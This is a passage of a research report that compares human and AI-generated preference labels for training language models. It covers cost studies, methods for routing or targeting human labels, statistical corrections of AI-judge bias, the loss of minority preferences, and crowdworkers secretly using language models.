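Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) found roughly this pattern in *Human or Synthetic?* when they compared human and synthetic preference data by cost. They priced a human preference pair at $1.30, based on an earlier project that had paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for about 40,000 samples. Their synthetic pairs cost about 1 cent each for helpfulness and 2 cents for summarisation. For $1,000, a developer could buy 769 human pairs or about 98,000 synthetic helpfulness pairs.

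An 8-billion-parameter model from the Tülu 3 project wrote the synthetic conversations, including both candidate responses. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, voted 32 times on which response in each pair was better, and the majority set the label. Judging accounted for about 99 percent of the cost. On helpfulness, 92 percent of the votes matched the majority on average, so a single vote would usually have given the same label, at a cost of about a twentieth of a cent.

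The researchers trained three base models, Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, first on the preferred responses and then on the pairs with DPO. They ran each setting twice. Another language model, gpt-oss-20b, compared the trained models' responses with reference responses from a test set. The win rate is the share of comparisons the trained model won.

Most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars of spending. After that, the win rate on helpfulness levelled off for Llama and Qwen, while Olmo's fell from 87.6 to 79.4 percent when spending reached $1,000. Models trained on up to $1,000 of HelpSteer3, a human-labelled dataset from Nvidia, stayed close to their untrained level. At $13,000, which buys 10,000 human pairs, HelpSteer3 beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo.

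Human data did worse on summarisation, where it came from TL;DR, a set of human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Even at $13,000, it stayed behind synthetic data for all three models. Llama reached a win rate of 59 percent with human data and 72 percent with synthetic data. Small amounts of human data made Qwen worse, as the extra dataset sizes tested for this model show:

| Human summary pairs | Cost | Qwen's win rate |
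|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

A developer who had stopped at 769 pairs would have concluded that human labels were harmful. Banerjee and colleagues tested no human dataset between 769 and 10,000 pairs on helpfulness, so human data could have overtaken synthetic data anywhere in that range. Their conclusions held for prices between $1.00 and $1.60 per human pair, but real prices vary more widely. At $10 a pair, which Lambert reports for some human data, the 10,000 pairs would cost $100,000.

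### Why the mixtures did badly

Banerjee and colleagues also divided $13,000 between the two sources, spending 95 to 99 percent of it on human data. Synthetic pairs are so cheap that people still labelled only 13 to 44 percent of the helpfulness pairs. Almost every mixture did worse than the better source alone. When Llama was trained on a mixture, its summaries won only 52 to 56 percent of comparisons, less than with either source alone.

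The regression cannot explain this last result. In the regression, adding human labels to AI labels moves the fitted weights closer to the true ones and reduces the noise, so the mixture always beats AI labels alone. Something else must have gone wrong in the experiment. The two datasets may have taught incompatible formats, since the summaries averaged 213 tokens after training on human data, 92 after training on synthetic data, and only 37 after training on the mixture.

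The experiment also did not test adding a few hundred human pairs to a synthetic dataset costing a few hundred dollars, the budget at which synthetic data worked best. A developer with little money would be most likely to try this mixture. The results are evidence against splitting a large budget by dollars, but they don't show whether a small number of human labels can improve a good synthetic dataset.

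### What the comparison leaves uncertain

The human and synthetic datasets differed in their prompts and responses as well as their labels. A base model trained on the Tülu model's responses learns to write like a modern assistant, whichever response the judge prefers. Some of the early gain from synthetic data may therefore come from the text rather than the AI labels. To compare the labels alone, people and a model would have to judge the same pairs of responses.

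The differences between human datasets were also large. Models trained on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) ended up below their untrained level in all three model families. The preferences in SHP come from Reddit scores, not from annotators instructed to compare answers. A comment counts as better if it had a higher score than an earlier comment on the same post. These scores also reflect humour and visibility, and the responses are forum comments, not an assistant's answers. Limiting the data to four question-and-answer forums and to pairs with a large difference in score did not close the gap. A count of "human labels" therefore means little without a description of how people gave them.

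Banerjee and colleagues checked their AI judge against two of the paper's own authors, who each labelled 50 comparisons per task:

| Agreement between | Helpfulness | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| The two people | 80% | 60% |
| First person and AI judge | 72% | 78% |
| Second person and AI judge | 76% | 66% |

With only 50 comparisons, the 72 percent agreement has a margin of error of about 12 points. The two people agreed too little about summaries for their labels to be a good test of the judge. The judge's instructions for summaries also told it to give no weight to whether a summary read like something a person would write. A higher win rate means that a model's responses are closer to what gpt-oss-20b prefers, but not necessarily to what people prefer. Language models supplied both the synthetic training labels and the final verdicts, so any preference they share would favour the synthetic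 data.

The study bears on reward models only indirectly, because it trained policies on the pairs without building a separate reward model. It also covered only one generation, so the judge's errors had no chance to pass to a successor. Labeling with Qwen-3-32B costs a developer only 1 or 2 cents per pair because someone else has already paid to make it a competent judge, and that price excludes any human data used to train it.

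### The case for no human labels

Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, had earlier trained a judge without human preference labels. They started with Llama-3-70B-Instruct and about 20,600 reasoning instructions that people had written to a chatbot. For each instruction, another model wrote a normal answer, then changed the instruction slightly and wrote a good answer to the changed version. If a user asks why the sky is blue, for example, the second answer might explain why sunsets are red. The second answer is well written but answers the wrong question, so the researchers know that the first should be preferred without asking anyone.

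The judge then assessed each pair 15 times, giving its reasoning and a verdict. The researchers kept one assessment that reached the right verdict, or dropped the pair if there was none, and fine-tuned the original Llama model on what remained. They repeated this for five rounds. The table gives the judge's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, and on two sets of human judgements:

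| Round | RewardBench | HelpSteer2, human ratings | MT-Bench, human choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 75.4 | 65.5 | 77.8 |
| 1 | 83.9 | 68.4 | 79.0 |
| 3 | 87.5 | 70.8 | 78.9 |
| 5 | 88.3 | 71.0 | 78.9 |

On RewardBench, the result beat the 85.6 that the same model reached after similar training on about 10,000 human-labelled examples from HelpSteer2. It came close to the 88.8 of a conventional reward model trained on that dataset. But while the score rose by 12.9 points on RewardBench, it rose by 5.5 on the human ratings and only 1.1 on the human choices in MT-Bench. MT-Bench may have had little room for improvement, since GPT-4 scored 79.1 on it.

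RewardBench is also a weak guide to general quality. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared 31 open reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* and found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to above 90 did not reliably improve results on seven other measures.

The method labels each pair by how it was built, so it doesn't reuse the judge's own opinions as labels. But it can only teach distinctions that someone knows how to build into the pairs. Noticing that an answer misses the question is useful, but people often have to choose between two relevant answers that differ in tone, length or level of detail. The method also still relied on human input, since people wrote the instructions and Meta had already tuned the starting model to be a helpful assistant.

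### Human labels as a guide for AI labels

Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI used a fairly small number of human labels to guide AI labelling on a very large scale. They collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets. Over 99 percent of these pairs contained prompts or responses that language models had written. They kept 26 million of the pairs and used them to train eight reward models, ranging from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

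The first stage had eight rounds. For each pair, language models described the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, and what a good answer should contain. Fewer than 20 trained annotators then checked a selection of pairs. They could use search engines and language models, but had to make the final decision themselves. Liu and colleagues call the annotators' decisions gold labels.

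A group of language models labelled about a million further pairs, chosen for their similarity to ones that the current reward model had got wrong. Before each decision, the system added up to eight similar gold pairs to the prompt as examples of how people had decided.

The second stage covered the remaining tens of millions of examples and involved no annotators. The researchers trained a separate "gold" reward model on the human-verified labels alone. For a large part of the data, they kept an existing label only if the gold model and either the main reward model or the AI judges agreed with it. When people checked a sample, they agreed with 86 percent of the labels that the two reward models had kept and 92 percent of the labels that the models had reversed. When two older reward models did the filtering instead, the figures were 71 and 60 percent.

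Liu and colleagues don't give the exact number of human labels. They say fewer than 500,000 pairs, or less than 2 percent of the final dataset, went through full human verification. They also say the team produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months, which implies a total of only 80,000 to 120,000, or less than half a percent of the dataset.

To find out whether the human labels mattered, they repeated the eight rounds using only language models and the current reward model. The table gives average scores on six benchmarks from an earlier version of the project. "Reversed labels added" means that the training set also included pairs whose original label the process had judged wrong, with that label reversed.

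| After round | No curation | AI only | Human-guided | AI only, reversed labels added | Human-guided, reversed labels added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70.0 | 71.0 | 71.0 | 70.5 | 73.0 |
| 1 | 70.5 | 71.5 | 74.0 | 71.0 | 77.0 |
| 4 | 71.0 | 72.2 | 75.0 | 72.0 | 79.0 |
| 8 | 72.2 | 74.2 | 79.0 | 74.5 | 83.0 |

By round 8, human guidance added 4.8 points without label reversal and 8.5 points with it. Reversing labels helped only when people had guided the process, presumably because the AI-only version often reversed labels that were right. Adding another 12 million uncurated pairs brought almost no improvement, so a shortage of pairs was not the problem.

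The gain from human labels depended on how the annotators worked. In a separate test, the same annotators labelled three similar sets of pairs under different conditions. When they saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels raised the reward model's score from 71.0 to 71.4. Adding the AI-written descriptions raised it to 72.1, and the full procedure with search engines and language models raised it to 74.2. The three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points before anyone relabelled them, so the gain of 0.4 from unaided human labels could be chance.

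Liu and colleagues therefore use "human annotation" to mean a person's decision made with a lot of help from AI. The annotators could search the web and consult the strongest models available, whereas the newest reasoning models were too expensive for the researchers to use for automatic labelling at scale. Some of the advantage of human guidance may come from these better tools. Liu and colleagues consider language models with tools more efficient than people at checking facts, mathematics and code.

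The final 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, or 88.6 with the reversed labels added. The best earlier open reward model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. On the one benchmark made up of real choices by chatbot users, the new model scored 77.3, or 79.8 with the reversed labels, and the older model scored 64.2.

A vote among all the language models used for labelling averaged 86.0, slightly better than the version without reversed labels. The vote did best on questions with objectively right or wrong answers, and scored 75.7 on the users' choices. The human-guided reward model was only 1.6 to 4.1 points better than the vote at predicting people's choices, but it is also much cheaper to run than a panel of large models.

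Liu and colleagues recommend about 100,000 carefully chosen human labels, but no experiment varied that number. The main comparison is between no human labels and the whole programme. Scores rose from round to round as human labels accumulated, but so did AI labels. In a worked budget, they suggest that 50,000 human labels might be enough, but they did not test this, and the AI labelling in that budget would cost more than the $25,000 left for it.

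Skywork's human labels also cost less, at an estimated 10 to 70 cents each, or $1,000 to $7,000 for 10,000 pairs, compared with $1.30 each in Banerjee and colleagues' comparison. At the lower end of that range, human data would have beaten synthetic data of equal cost on helpfulness for two of the three models. However, the two prices cover different work. Skywork's annotators judged existing responses, whereas the $1.30 price comes from a project in which crowdworkers also had to hold the conversations.

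### Human reasons as well as choices

A developer may need fewer human examples if annotators also explain their choices. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, tested this with generative reward models, which write a critique of both responses before choosing one. Training usually rewards such a model whenever it chooses correctly. With only two options, it will often be right by luck, and training then reinforces a bad critique.

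The training set had 60,000 preference pairs, each labelled to show which response was better. Only 12,000 also had critiques written by people, so the human share of 20 percent refers to critiques, not preference labels. The other 48,000 pairs came from public datasets, some labelled by people and some produced automatically.

A large language model first turned each human critique into a short list of key points, such as a specific calculation error in one of the responses. Li and colleagues then trained a helper model to write lists like these for any pair, and a second one to check critiques against them. The checker marks every point as matched, missing or incorrect. With m, u and e as the numbers of each, the quality score of a critique is

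2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that matches three points, misses one and gets one wrong scores 6/9, or 0.67. The reward model gets this score as a bonus only when its choice is right, on top of the reward for the choice itself. If all of its attempts at a pair end in the wrong choice, it gets the list and the checker's marks, but not the right answer, and tries again. After training, it works without the two helpers.

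A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 69.2 on seven benchmarks with this method and 65.9 when training rewarded only the format and the final choice. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma model averaged 70.3 and 67.4. Scores rose on tests built on human judgements too, including one set of instruction-following responses where the Qwen model's agreement with people rose from 56.2 to 62.6 percent. Policies trained with the improved Gemma reward model also scored higher on three further benchmarks.

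Almost all of the gain depended on extending the human criteria to pairs without critiques. When Li and colleagues applied the critique scores and guided retries only to the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, the Gemma model averaged 67.4, the same as with no critiques. When they stopped training the list-writing helper after it had learned from the human critiques, the average was 66.7. The helper had to keep learning from the ordinary preference labels before its lists were useful on pairs without critiques.

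Li and colleagues also tested 0, 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 human critiques with the same 60,000 preference labels. Performance improved with each increase, and even a few critiques gave some of the gain. But the large language model that turned critiques into key points also marked the examples from which the checker learned. Removing the human critiques therefore also removed that model's contribution, so the test can't show how much of the improvement came from people. A run in which the same model wrote key points from the pairs, without a human critique, would have separated the human contribution from the model's.

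### What companies disclose

The studies above are mostly about small open models, and much less is public about commercial ones. Meta's figure of 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2 dates from 2023. InternLM2's developers trained their reward models on 2.4 million preference pairs but, according to Liu and colleagues, did not release the pairs. Skywork has published its method and a rough limit on the number of human labels.

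There seems to be no published figure for the human share of preference labels in any of today's leading commercial assistants. Such a figure would be hard to interpret without knowing how much the annotators relied on AI, whether they judged responses from the latest policy, and how many labels came from earlier generations. Skywork's dataset, for example, could be described as almost entirely AI-labelled or as human-guided throughout. People verified under 2 percent of its final labels, but their decisions influenced the rest through the examples in the prompts and the gold reward model.

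### The human share over several generations

A share of human labels that is large enough for one generation may be too small for ten, because bias from recycled AI labels can build up with each generation. No published study appears to have tested this by varying the human share of preference labels over several generations of reward models and policies.

Liu and colleagues come closest to testing how many human labels a reward model needs over repeated rounds. They ran eight rounds with and without human guidance, but compared only those two conditions. Their responses also came from a fixed public collection, so no policy changed in reaction to the reward model. Wolf and colleagues retrained the policy in each round, but without any human labels. Taori and Hashimoto varied the share of human data over many rounds, but not for preference labels. Wang and colleagues ran five rounds and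 used no human preference labels at any point.

The missing experiment would not be especially expensive. Researchers could compare human shares of 0, 1, 10, 50 and 100 percent, running each condition for five generations with 10,000 new preference labels per generation. Each condition would need its own human labels, because the policies would soon write different responses. At $1.30 each, the 80,500 human labels would cost about $105,000, plus the cost of having people judge the final policies.

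## Which human labels are worth collecting

A developer with a small budget for human labels has to choose which pairs people will judge. Earlier sections narrow the choice somewhat. The responses should come from the current policy, and the annotators should be comparing answers deliberately, unlike the Reddit users whose votes make up SHP. That still leaves far more pairs than most developers can afford to have labeled.

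Suppose an AI judge has labelled 10,000 pairs, 2,000 of them wrongly, and the developer can buy 500 human labels. People could label the pairs the judge most likely got wrong, to replace as many bad labels as possible. Or they could label 500 random pairs, which would show how the judge's choices differ from people's on average. The developer could then correct for that difference across the whole dataset.

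Replacing labels one by one achieves little. Random human labels would fix about 100 of the 2,000 errors, and even perfect targeting would fix only 500. Targeting helps mainly if a reward model can learn from the corrected pairs how to label the others.

### Finding the pairs that AI labels get wrong

*Hybrid Preferences*, by Miranda and colleagues (2025), treats the choice as a routing problem, in which each pair goes to either a person or a language model. As *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes it, their method, HyPER, predicts how well a reward model would perform after training on various mixtures of human and AI labels, then picks the routing with the best prediction. Comparing whole mixtures makes sense because a human label is less useful if fifty similar pairs already have one. But the predictor must learn from reward models trained on known mixtures, so those models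 have to be trained before the method can save any human labeling. Miranda and colleagues tested it on reward models and on picking the best of several responses. They left open whether the gains carry over to policies trained with DPO or reinforcement learning.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, look for individual pairs instead. Their method has five steps:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, following a description of the task and the criteria for a good response.
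2. A reward model trains on these labels. For each pair, the researchers take its score for the response that GPT-4o chose and subtract its score for the other one. A large positive margin means that the label fits the patterns the reward model found in the rest of the data. A margin near zero or below means that it doesn't.
3. If the margin is strongly negative, the method reverses the label without asking anyone. People start labelling at the point where these automatic reversals stop.
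4. The next training set contains the human-labelled pairs, each repeated four times, and the AI-labelled pairs with high margins. It leaves out many of the doubtful ones.
5. A new reward model trains on this set, and the process repeats. The final reward model labels the whole dataset.

The loop runs on a random quarter of the data, and people label 4 percent of that quarter in each round. On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, human labels for 6 percent of the full dataset (about 9,700 pairs) raised accuracy on test pairs from GPT-4o's 74.7 percent to 89.6 percent. On the TL;DR summaries, labels for 7 percent (about 6,500 pairs) raised it from 78.8 to 88.0 percent.

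Xu and colleagues also trained policies with DPO and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare their responses with those of the starting model. The table shows how often the trained policy won:

| Labels used for training | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on 6–7% of pairs, chosen at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF, with human labels on 6–7% of pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
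| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The targeted labels beat a fully human-labelled dataset, but the researchers simulated the human annotators with altered labels from the two public datasets. They trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then reversed every label that didn't match the model's prediction, which was 25 percent of HH-RLHF and 20 percent of TL;DR. They reasoned that annotators' mistakes tend to fall among the low-margin pairs that the method sends to people.

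The reversals also removed genuine disagreement and left labels that a reward model can, by construction, predict. This probably explains much of the 90 percent accuracy, since Anthropic's own reward model predicted at most 74 percent of people's choices. A developer who sends hard pairs to real annotators may get some of the noisiest labels in the dataset.

The comparison with random human labels is not quite fair either, because the full method also repeated the human labels and left out doubtful pairs, while the random baseline did neither. In a test with GPT-4o mini as the first labeller, five rounds of the full method raised accuracy on HH-RLHF from 75.0 to 87.7 percent. Without those two steps, accuracy reached only 75.8 percent, about the same as the 75.7 percent with no human labels. Sending the right pairs to people therefore achieved almost nothing on its own, and the results don't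 show how much of the advantage over random labels came from the choice of pairs.

The method can also miss errors that GPT-4o makes consistently. If GPT-4o always prefers the longer answer, the reward model learns that preference and gives the wrong labels high margins, so they enter the next training set as reliable data. People check some high-margin pairs, but less than 0.1 percent of the data, and the check is meant to catch a major misunderstanding of the task. The Skywork project of Liu and colleagues is less exposed to this problem because it uses human labels to find the reward model's mistakes, so a consistent bias can show up wherever those labels cover it.

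A developer can also choose the most informative comparisons to label. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, adapt the Swiss system from chess tournaments, in which players meet opponents with similar records. Their version favours pairings expected to yield a lot of information, and they report that it clearly beats random pairing when the annotation budget is small.

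### Correcting AI labels with a random sample

Suppose the developer wants to know how often people prefer the longer of two responses. An AI judge picks the longer one in 62 percent of 100,000 pairs. People label another 500 pairs, drawn at random. They prefer the longer response in 55 percent of these, and the judge picks it in 63 percent of the same pairs. The judge seems to pick the longer response 8 points too often, so the corrected estimate is 62 − 8 = 54 percent.

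This is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the formula for N pairs with only an AI label and n pairs with both:

estimate = average AI label on the N pairs + average of (human label − AI label) on the n pairs

If both sets are random samples from the same population, the estimate is right on average, however biased the judge is. But with a poor judge, the difference between the two labels varies so much that the human labels alone would give a more precise answer. The remedy is to multiply the AI terms by a weight that depends on how closely the two kinds of label are related. With the best weight, the variance of the estimate is

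Var(Y)/n × (1 − r² × N/(N + n))

where Y is the human label and r is its correlation with the AI label. Because Var(Y)/n is the variance from the human labels alone, the AI labels can no longer make the estimate worse.

With r = 0.7 and a very large N, the variance falls to 1 − 0.49 = 0.51 of its original value, so 500 human labels are worth about 980. With r = 0.9 it falls to 0.19, and they are worth about 2,630. The table shows how many ordinary human labels each one replaces:

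| Correlation r | 10 AI labels per human label | Unlimited AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 3.8 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50 |

A high correlation is harder to reach than high agreement. If people and the judge each pick the longer response about half the time, the correlation r is twice the agreement rate minus 1. Agreement of 85 percent gives r = 0.7, and r = 0.9 requires 95 percent. The AI judge in Banerjee and colleagues' cost comparison agreed with one person on 72 percent of the helpfulness pairs and with another on 76 percent. At that level, each human label would be worth only 1.2 to 1.4 labels used without the judge.

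Disagreement among people limits the gain too. If every pair divides people four to one, a judge that always picked the majority's choice would match a random person's label only 80 percent of the time. The correlation could then be at most 0.6, and each human label would be worth at most 1.6 labels used without the judge. Developers can gain a little more by recording the judge's probabilities instead of only its choice. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that doing so can materially affect the efficiency of this kind of correction.

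### Judges no better than the model they judge

Dorner and colleagues worked out how many trusted labels the correction can save when a developer estimates a new model's score, meaning the share of its answers that are correct. Their theorem applies when the judge is right at least half the time, but no more often than the model. In that case r² is at most one half, so the correction saves at most half of the trusted labels, however many AI verdicts the developer adds.

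To see why, suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 900 of them right, and the judge grades 900 of the 1,000 correctly. The judge then makes 100 mistakes, as many as the model does. In the most useful case, it rejects all 100 wrong answers and also 100 right ones, so half of its rejections are false alarms. Then r² is 0.44, and each trusted label is worth 1.8 labels.

A judge can agree with the truth most of the time and still save no labels. If nine in ten answers are good, a judge that approved nine in ten at random would be right 82 percent of the time and would get the average score right, but its verdicts would have no correlation with the truth.

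The theorem assumes that the answers with trusted labels and the additional answers with AI verdicts are independent random samples from the same population. The true scores and the verdicts must both mark each answer as simply right or wrong. The method must be unbiased and may not use knowledge about which questions the judge tends to get wrong. Under these conditions, no method beats prediction-powered inference with the best weight. For judges that give probabilities, Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit, but only for prediction-powered inference. The limit also loosens if the judge is better than the model. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could make each trusted label worth up to four.

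In tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, the best possible gain was below a factor of two, and often much smaller, except when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. The models tested are old, but the theorem does not depend on which models a developer uses. Earlier applications of the correction to model evaluation rarely increased the effective number of trusted labels by more than 50 percent.

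The theorem often doesn't apply to preference comparisons, because a model's score there is its win rate, which can be lower than the judge's rate of agreement with people. For example, a model might win 60 percent of its comparisons while the judge agrees with people on 80 percent. The correlation still limits the saving. On MT-Bench, where the judge agreed with experts about 85 percent of the time, an expert label was worth nearly two in some cases but never more.

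Dorner and colleagues mention several ways around the limit. Checking an answer may be much easier than producing it, or a developer may have enough data to train a specialised judge. Dividing the questions into groups and correcting each group separately can also help, but when they tried this on leading models, it rarely more than doubled the value of a label.

### Corrected preference training

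The same idea can correct the loss used to train a policy or reward model. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) apply it to DPO in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*. They calculate the loss on all the AI labels and subtract an estimate of its bias. They estimate the bias from pairs with both kinds of label, as the average loss with the AI label minus the average loss with the human label.

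If the human comparisons cover responses from a different policy, such as an older one, the method gives more weight to pairs that resemble the AI-labelled ones. If the policy behind the AI-labelled pairs is four times as likely as the older policy to write each response in a human-labelled pair, that pair counts sixteen times, so a few pairs can dominate the correction. Reweighting can't help with responses the older policy never wrote, and the guarantee assumes there are none. So once the policy has changed a lot, reweighting old comparisons is a poor substitute for collecting new ones.

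In the theoretical upper bound on the policy's loss of reward, the term that depends on human labels is proportional to √(d/n), where d is the rate at which the AI judge disagrees with people and n is the number of human labels. A judge that disagrees with people on 10 percent of pairs would therefore need a quarter as many human labels as one that disagrees on 40 percent, for the same guarantee.

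In one experiment, the researchers trained a small model to continue film reviews in a positive tone. GPT-4o mini supplied the "human" labels, and the researchers created the "AI" labels by reversing a random 40 percent of them. A random fifth of the pairs had both kinds of label. Ordinary DPO on the mixture produced a policy that beat the starting model in 83.9 percent of comparisons. The corrected version won 93.3 percent, and a policy trained on all the true labels won 96.1 percent.

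Random reversals are a mild test because they add noise without favouring any kind of response. If 90 percent of the true labels favour A over B, 58 percent still do after the reversals, so the mixture still favours A. A real judge with a strong bias towards length could favour the wrong response, and the correction is meant to address this kind of error. *DeDPO* (2026) applies a similar correction to synthetic preference labels for image generators.

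Removing all the bias can be a bad bargain when human labels are very scarce. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, show that every unbiased correction of this type leaves a variance of at least S/n in each training step. Here n is the number of human labels in the step, and S measures the part of their effect on training that the AI labels cannot predict. Adding AI labels does not lower this limit. The researchers therefore apply only a share, a, of the correction. If training on AI labels alone would be off by B, and AI labels are plentiful, the best share is

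a = B² / (B² + S/n)

With B² = 0.01, S = 1 and 100 human labels, a is one half. The expected squared error is then 0.005, compared with 0.01 for either the full correction or the AI labels alone. With 10,000 human labels, a rises to 0.99, so the correction is nearly complete.

The developer doesn't know B or S in advance, so the method adjusts the share during training. In tests on models of up to 3 billion parameters, Frankel and colleagues report that it outperforms earlier corrections for reward models, DPO and reinforcement learning when human labels are scarce. But their analysis covers a single training run. If the resulting model labels the data for its successor, a bias that was worth accepting in one run could be added again in every generation.

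Research outside preference learning suggests that correction has a drawback. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) repeated 37 annotation tasks from published social science with 18 language models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even with the best models, AI labels led to the wrong conclusion for about 31 percent of the hypotheses. When the tests were for effects that did not exist, about 10 percent gave a false positive with only 100 human labels and no AI labels, compared with 30 to 40 percent with uncorrected mixtures of human and AI labels.

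Statistical correction brought false positives down to the intended level but raised the rate of missed real effects by up to 60 percentage points. The variance formula would predict this for a weak correlation, because the corrected estimate is then hardly more precise than one based on the few human labels alone.

### Why hard pairs cannot replace a random sample

The same human labels can't serve both purposes well, because a targeted sample gives a misleading estimate of the judge's overall error rate. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 pairs are hard, and the judge is wrong on 60 percent of them but on only 5 percent of the other 9,000. Its overall error rate is 10.5 percent. If a developer has people label 500 of the hard pairs, the measured error rate will be about 60 percent. No later calculation can recover the overall rate from these labels, because the easy pairs had no chance of being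 in the sample.

One sample can serve both purposes if every pair has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Suppose the developer gives each hard pair a 40 percent chance and each easy pair a 1 in 90 chance, which selects about 500 pairs in total. An error among the hard pairs then counts 2.5 times, and an error among the easy ones counts 90 times. On average, people find 240 errors among the hard pairs and 5 among the easy ones, so the weighted total is 600 + 450 = 1,050, the true number of errors.

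This design finds nearly five times as many errors as 500 random pairs would. But its estimate of the overall error rate is less precise, with a standard error of about 2.0 percentage points instead of 1.4, because the estimate depends heavily on the few errors found among the easy pairs. How much to favour hard pairs depends on whether the developer mainly wants to fix labels or to measure the judge.

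Statisticians call the weighted approach active inference. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) explains that ordinary prediction-powered inference uses the AI's predictions to improve an estimate but not to choose which items people label, so people may spend time on items the AI already gets right. Active inference uses the AI's uncertainty to choose the items, then weights each one by the inverse of its selection probability. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) uses a language model's confidence to guide the choice.

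The best selection probabilities depend on where the judge makes mistakes, which the developer has to estimate from the labels collected so far. *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) notes that using earlier labels to choose later ones makes the labels depend on one another, which complicates the statistics. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) deals with a related problem where people's earlier preferences influence which two models they compare next.

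RLTHF selects pairs by a fixed rule, so its human labels can't measure how biased its AI labels are. A developer using such a method could set aside part of the budget for a random sample. In the example, 100 random pairs would be enough to estimate the judge's overall error rate to within about 6 percentage points.

### Whose preferences the labels keep

So far, this report has counted the judge as wrong whenever it disagreed with a human label, but people also disagree with one another. According to *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), most preference models treat one annotator's label as a random draw from the whole population's preferences. If 60 percent of people prefer A, a label has a 60 percent chance of favouring A, so collecting one label on each of many similar pairs preserves the 60/40 split.

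Keeping only the majority's choice for each pair does not preserve how divided people are. If 60 percent of people prefer A to B, A wins the majority vote 65 percent of the time with three labelers and 85 percent of the time with 25. That is right if the minority made mistakes, but not if they wanted something different. Asking the same people again later would help to tell which, because a careless choice is more likely to change than a real preference.

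In the RLTHF experiments, a single reward model reversed a quarter of the labels in HH-RLHF, or about 40,000 human judgements. Xu and colleagues defend the reversals on the grounds that DPO worked better with them, winning 55.7 percent of comparisons with the starting model instead of 51.0 percent. But Claude judged those comparisons, so the result can't show whether the people whose choices were reversed would agree. No one has measured how many of the reversed labels were mistakes and how many were minority preferences.

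Taori and Hashimoto's image classifier turned a 70 percent majority into a 90 percent one. This is clearer evidence that model labels can shrink a minority, although those labels described photographs, not preferences. A developer also can't assume that AI labels are safe wherever people agree, because Baumann and colleagues found no correlation between how much human annotators agreed on a task and how often AI labels led to wrong conclusions.

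A correction based on a random sample can restore the average preference but still misrepresent a small group's preferences. If 5 percent of users belong to the group, a random sample of 500 labels contains about 25 from its members, so the margin of error for their preferences is about 20 percentage points. With 250 labels from the group, the margin would be about 6 points.

*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) uses this kind of oversampling. The method starts with a random batch of human labels and trains a model to predict, from annotators' demographic profiles, how far the AI labels will be from theirs. It then gives groups that the AI represents badly a higher chance of selection. Weighting by the inverse of that chance keeps the estimate for each group unbiased.

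*Who Should We Listen to More?* addresses a similar concern in preference training. It collects human labels for selected comparisons, uses the AI's probabilities for the rest, and trains a policy on both with DPO. It evaluates a choice of comparisons by social welfare, taking into account how accurately the training labels represent the preferences of each of several personas. However, better labels for each group do not determine whose preferences a single reward model should follow.

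### Whether a person made the choice

All these methods assume that the human labels come from people. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West tested this in 2023 by paying crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise abstracts. From workers' keystrokes and a classifier for synthetic text, they estimated that 33 to 46 percent had used a language model. In a follow-up study the same year, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that about 30 percent of workers used one when given no instructions about language models. Asking workers not to use them and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, roughly halved the rate.

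Both studies were about writing, so the percentages may not apply to preference labels. Choosing between two responses takes less effort than writing a summary, which leaves less reason to cheat. But cheating would be harder to detect, because a click contains no text to check for signs of synthetic writing.

Labels copied from the AI judge would weaken the correction for its bias, and the developer could easily miss the problem. Suppose the judge favours length by 9 points, and a third of the "human" labels come from workers who asked the same model. The measured bias is then only 6 points, and collecting more labels from the same workers doesn't fix the error. Copying also makes the judge look more reliable. If it agrees with real people 75 percent of the time, the measured agreement rises to 83 percent. The developer would conclude that each human label used with the judge is worth 1.8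 labels used alone, instead of 1.3, and might buy fewer.

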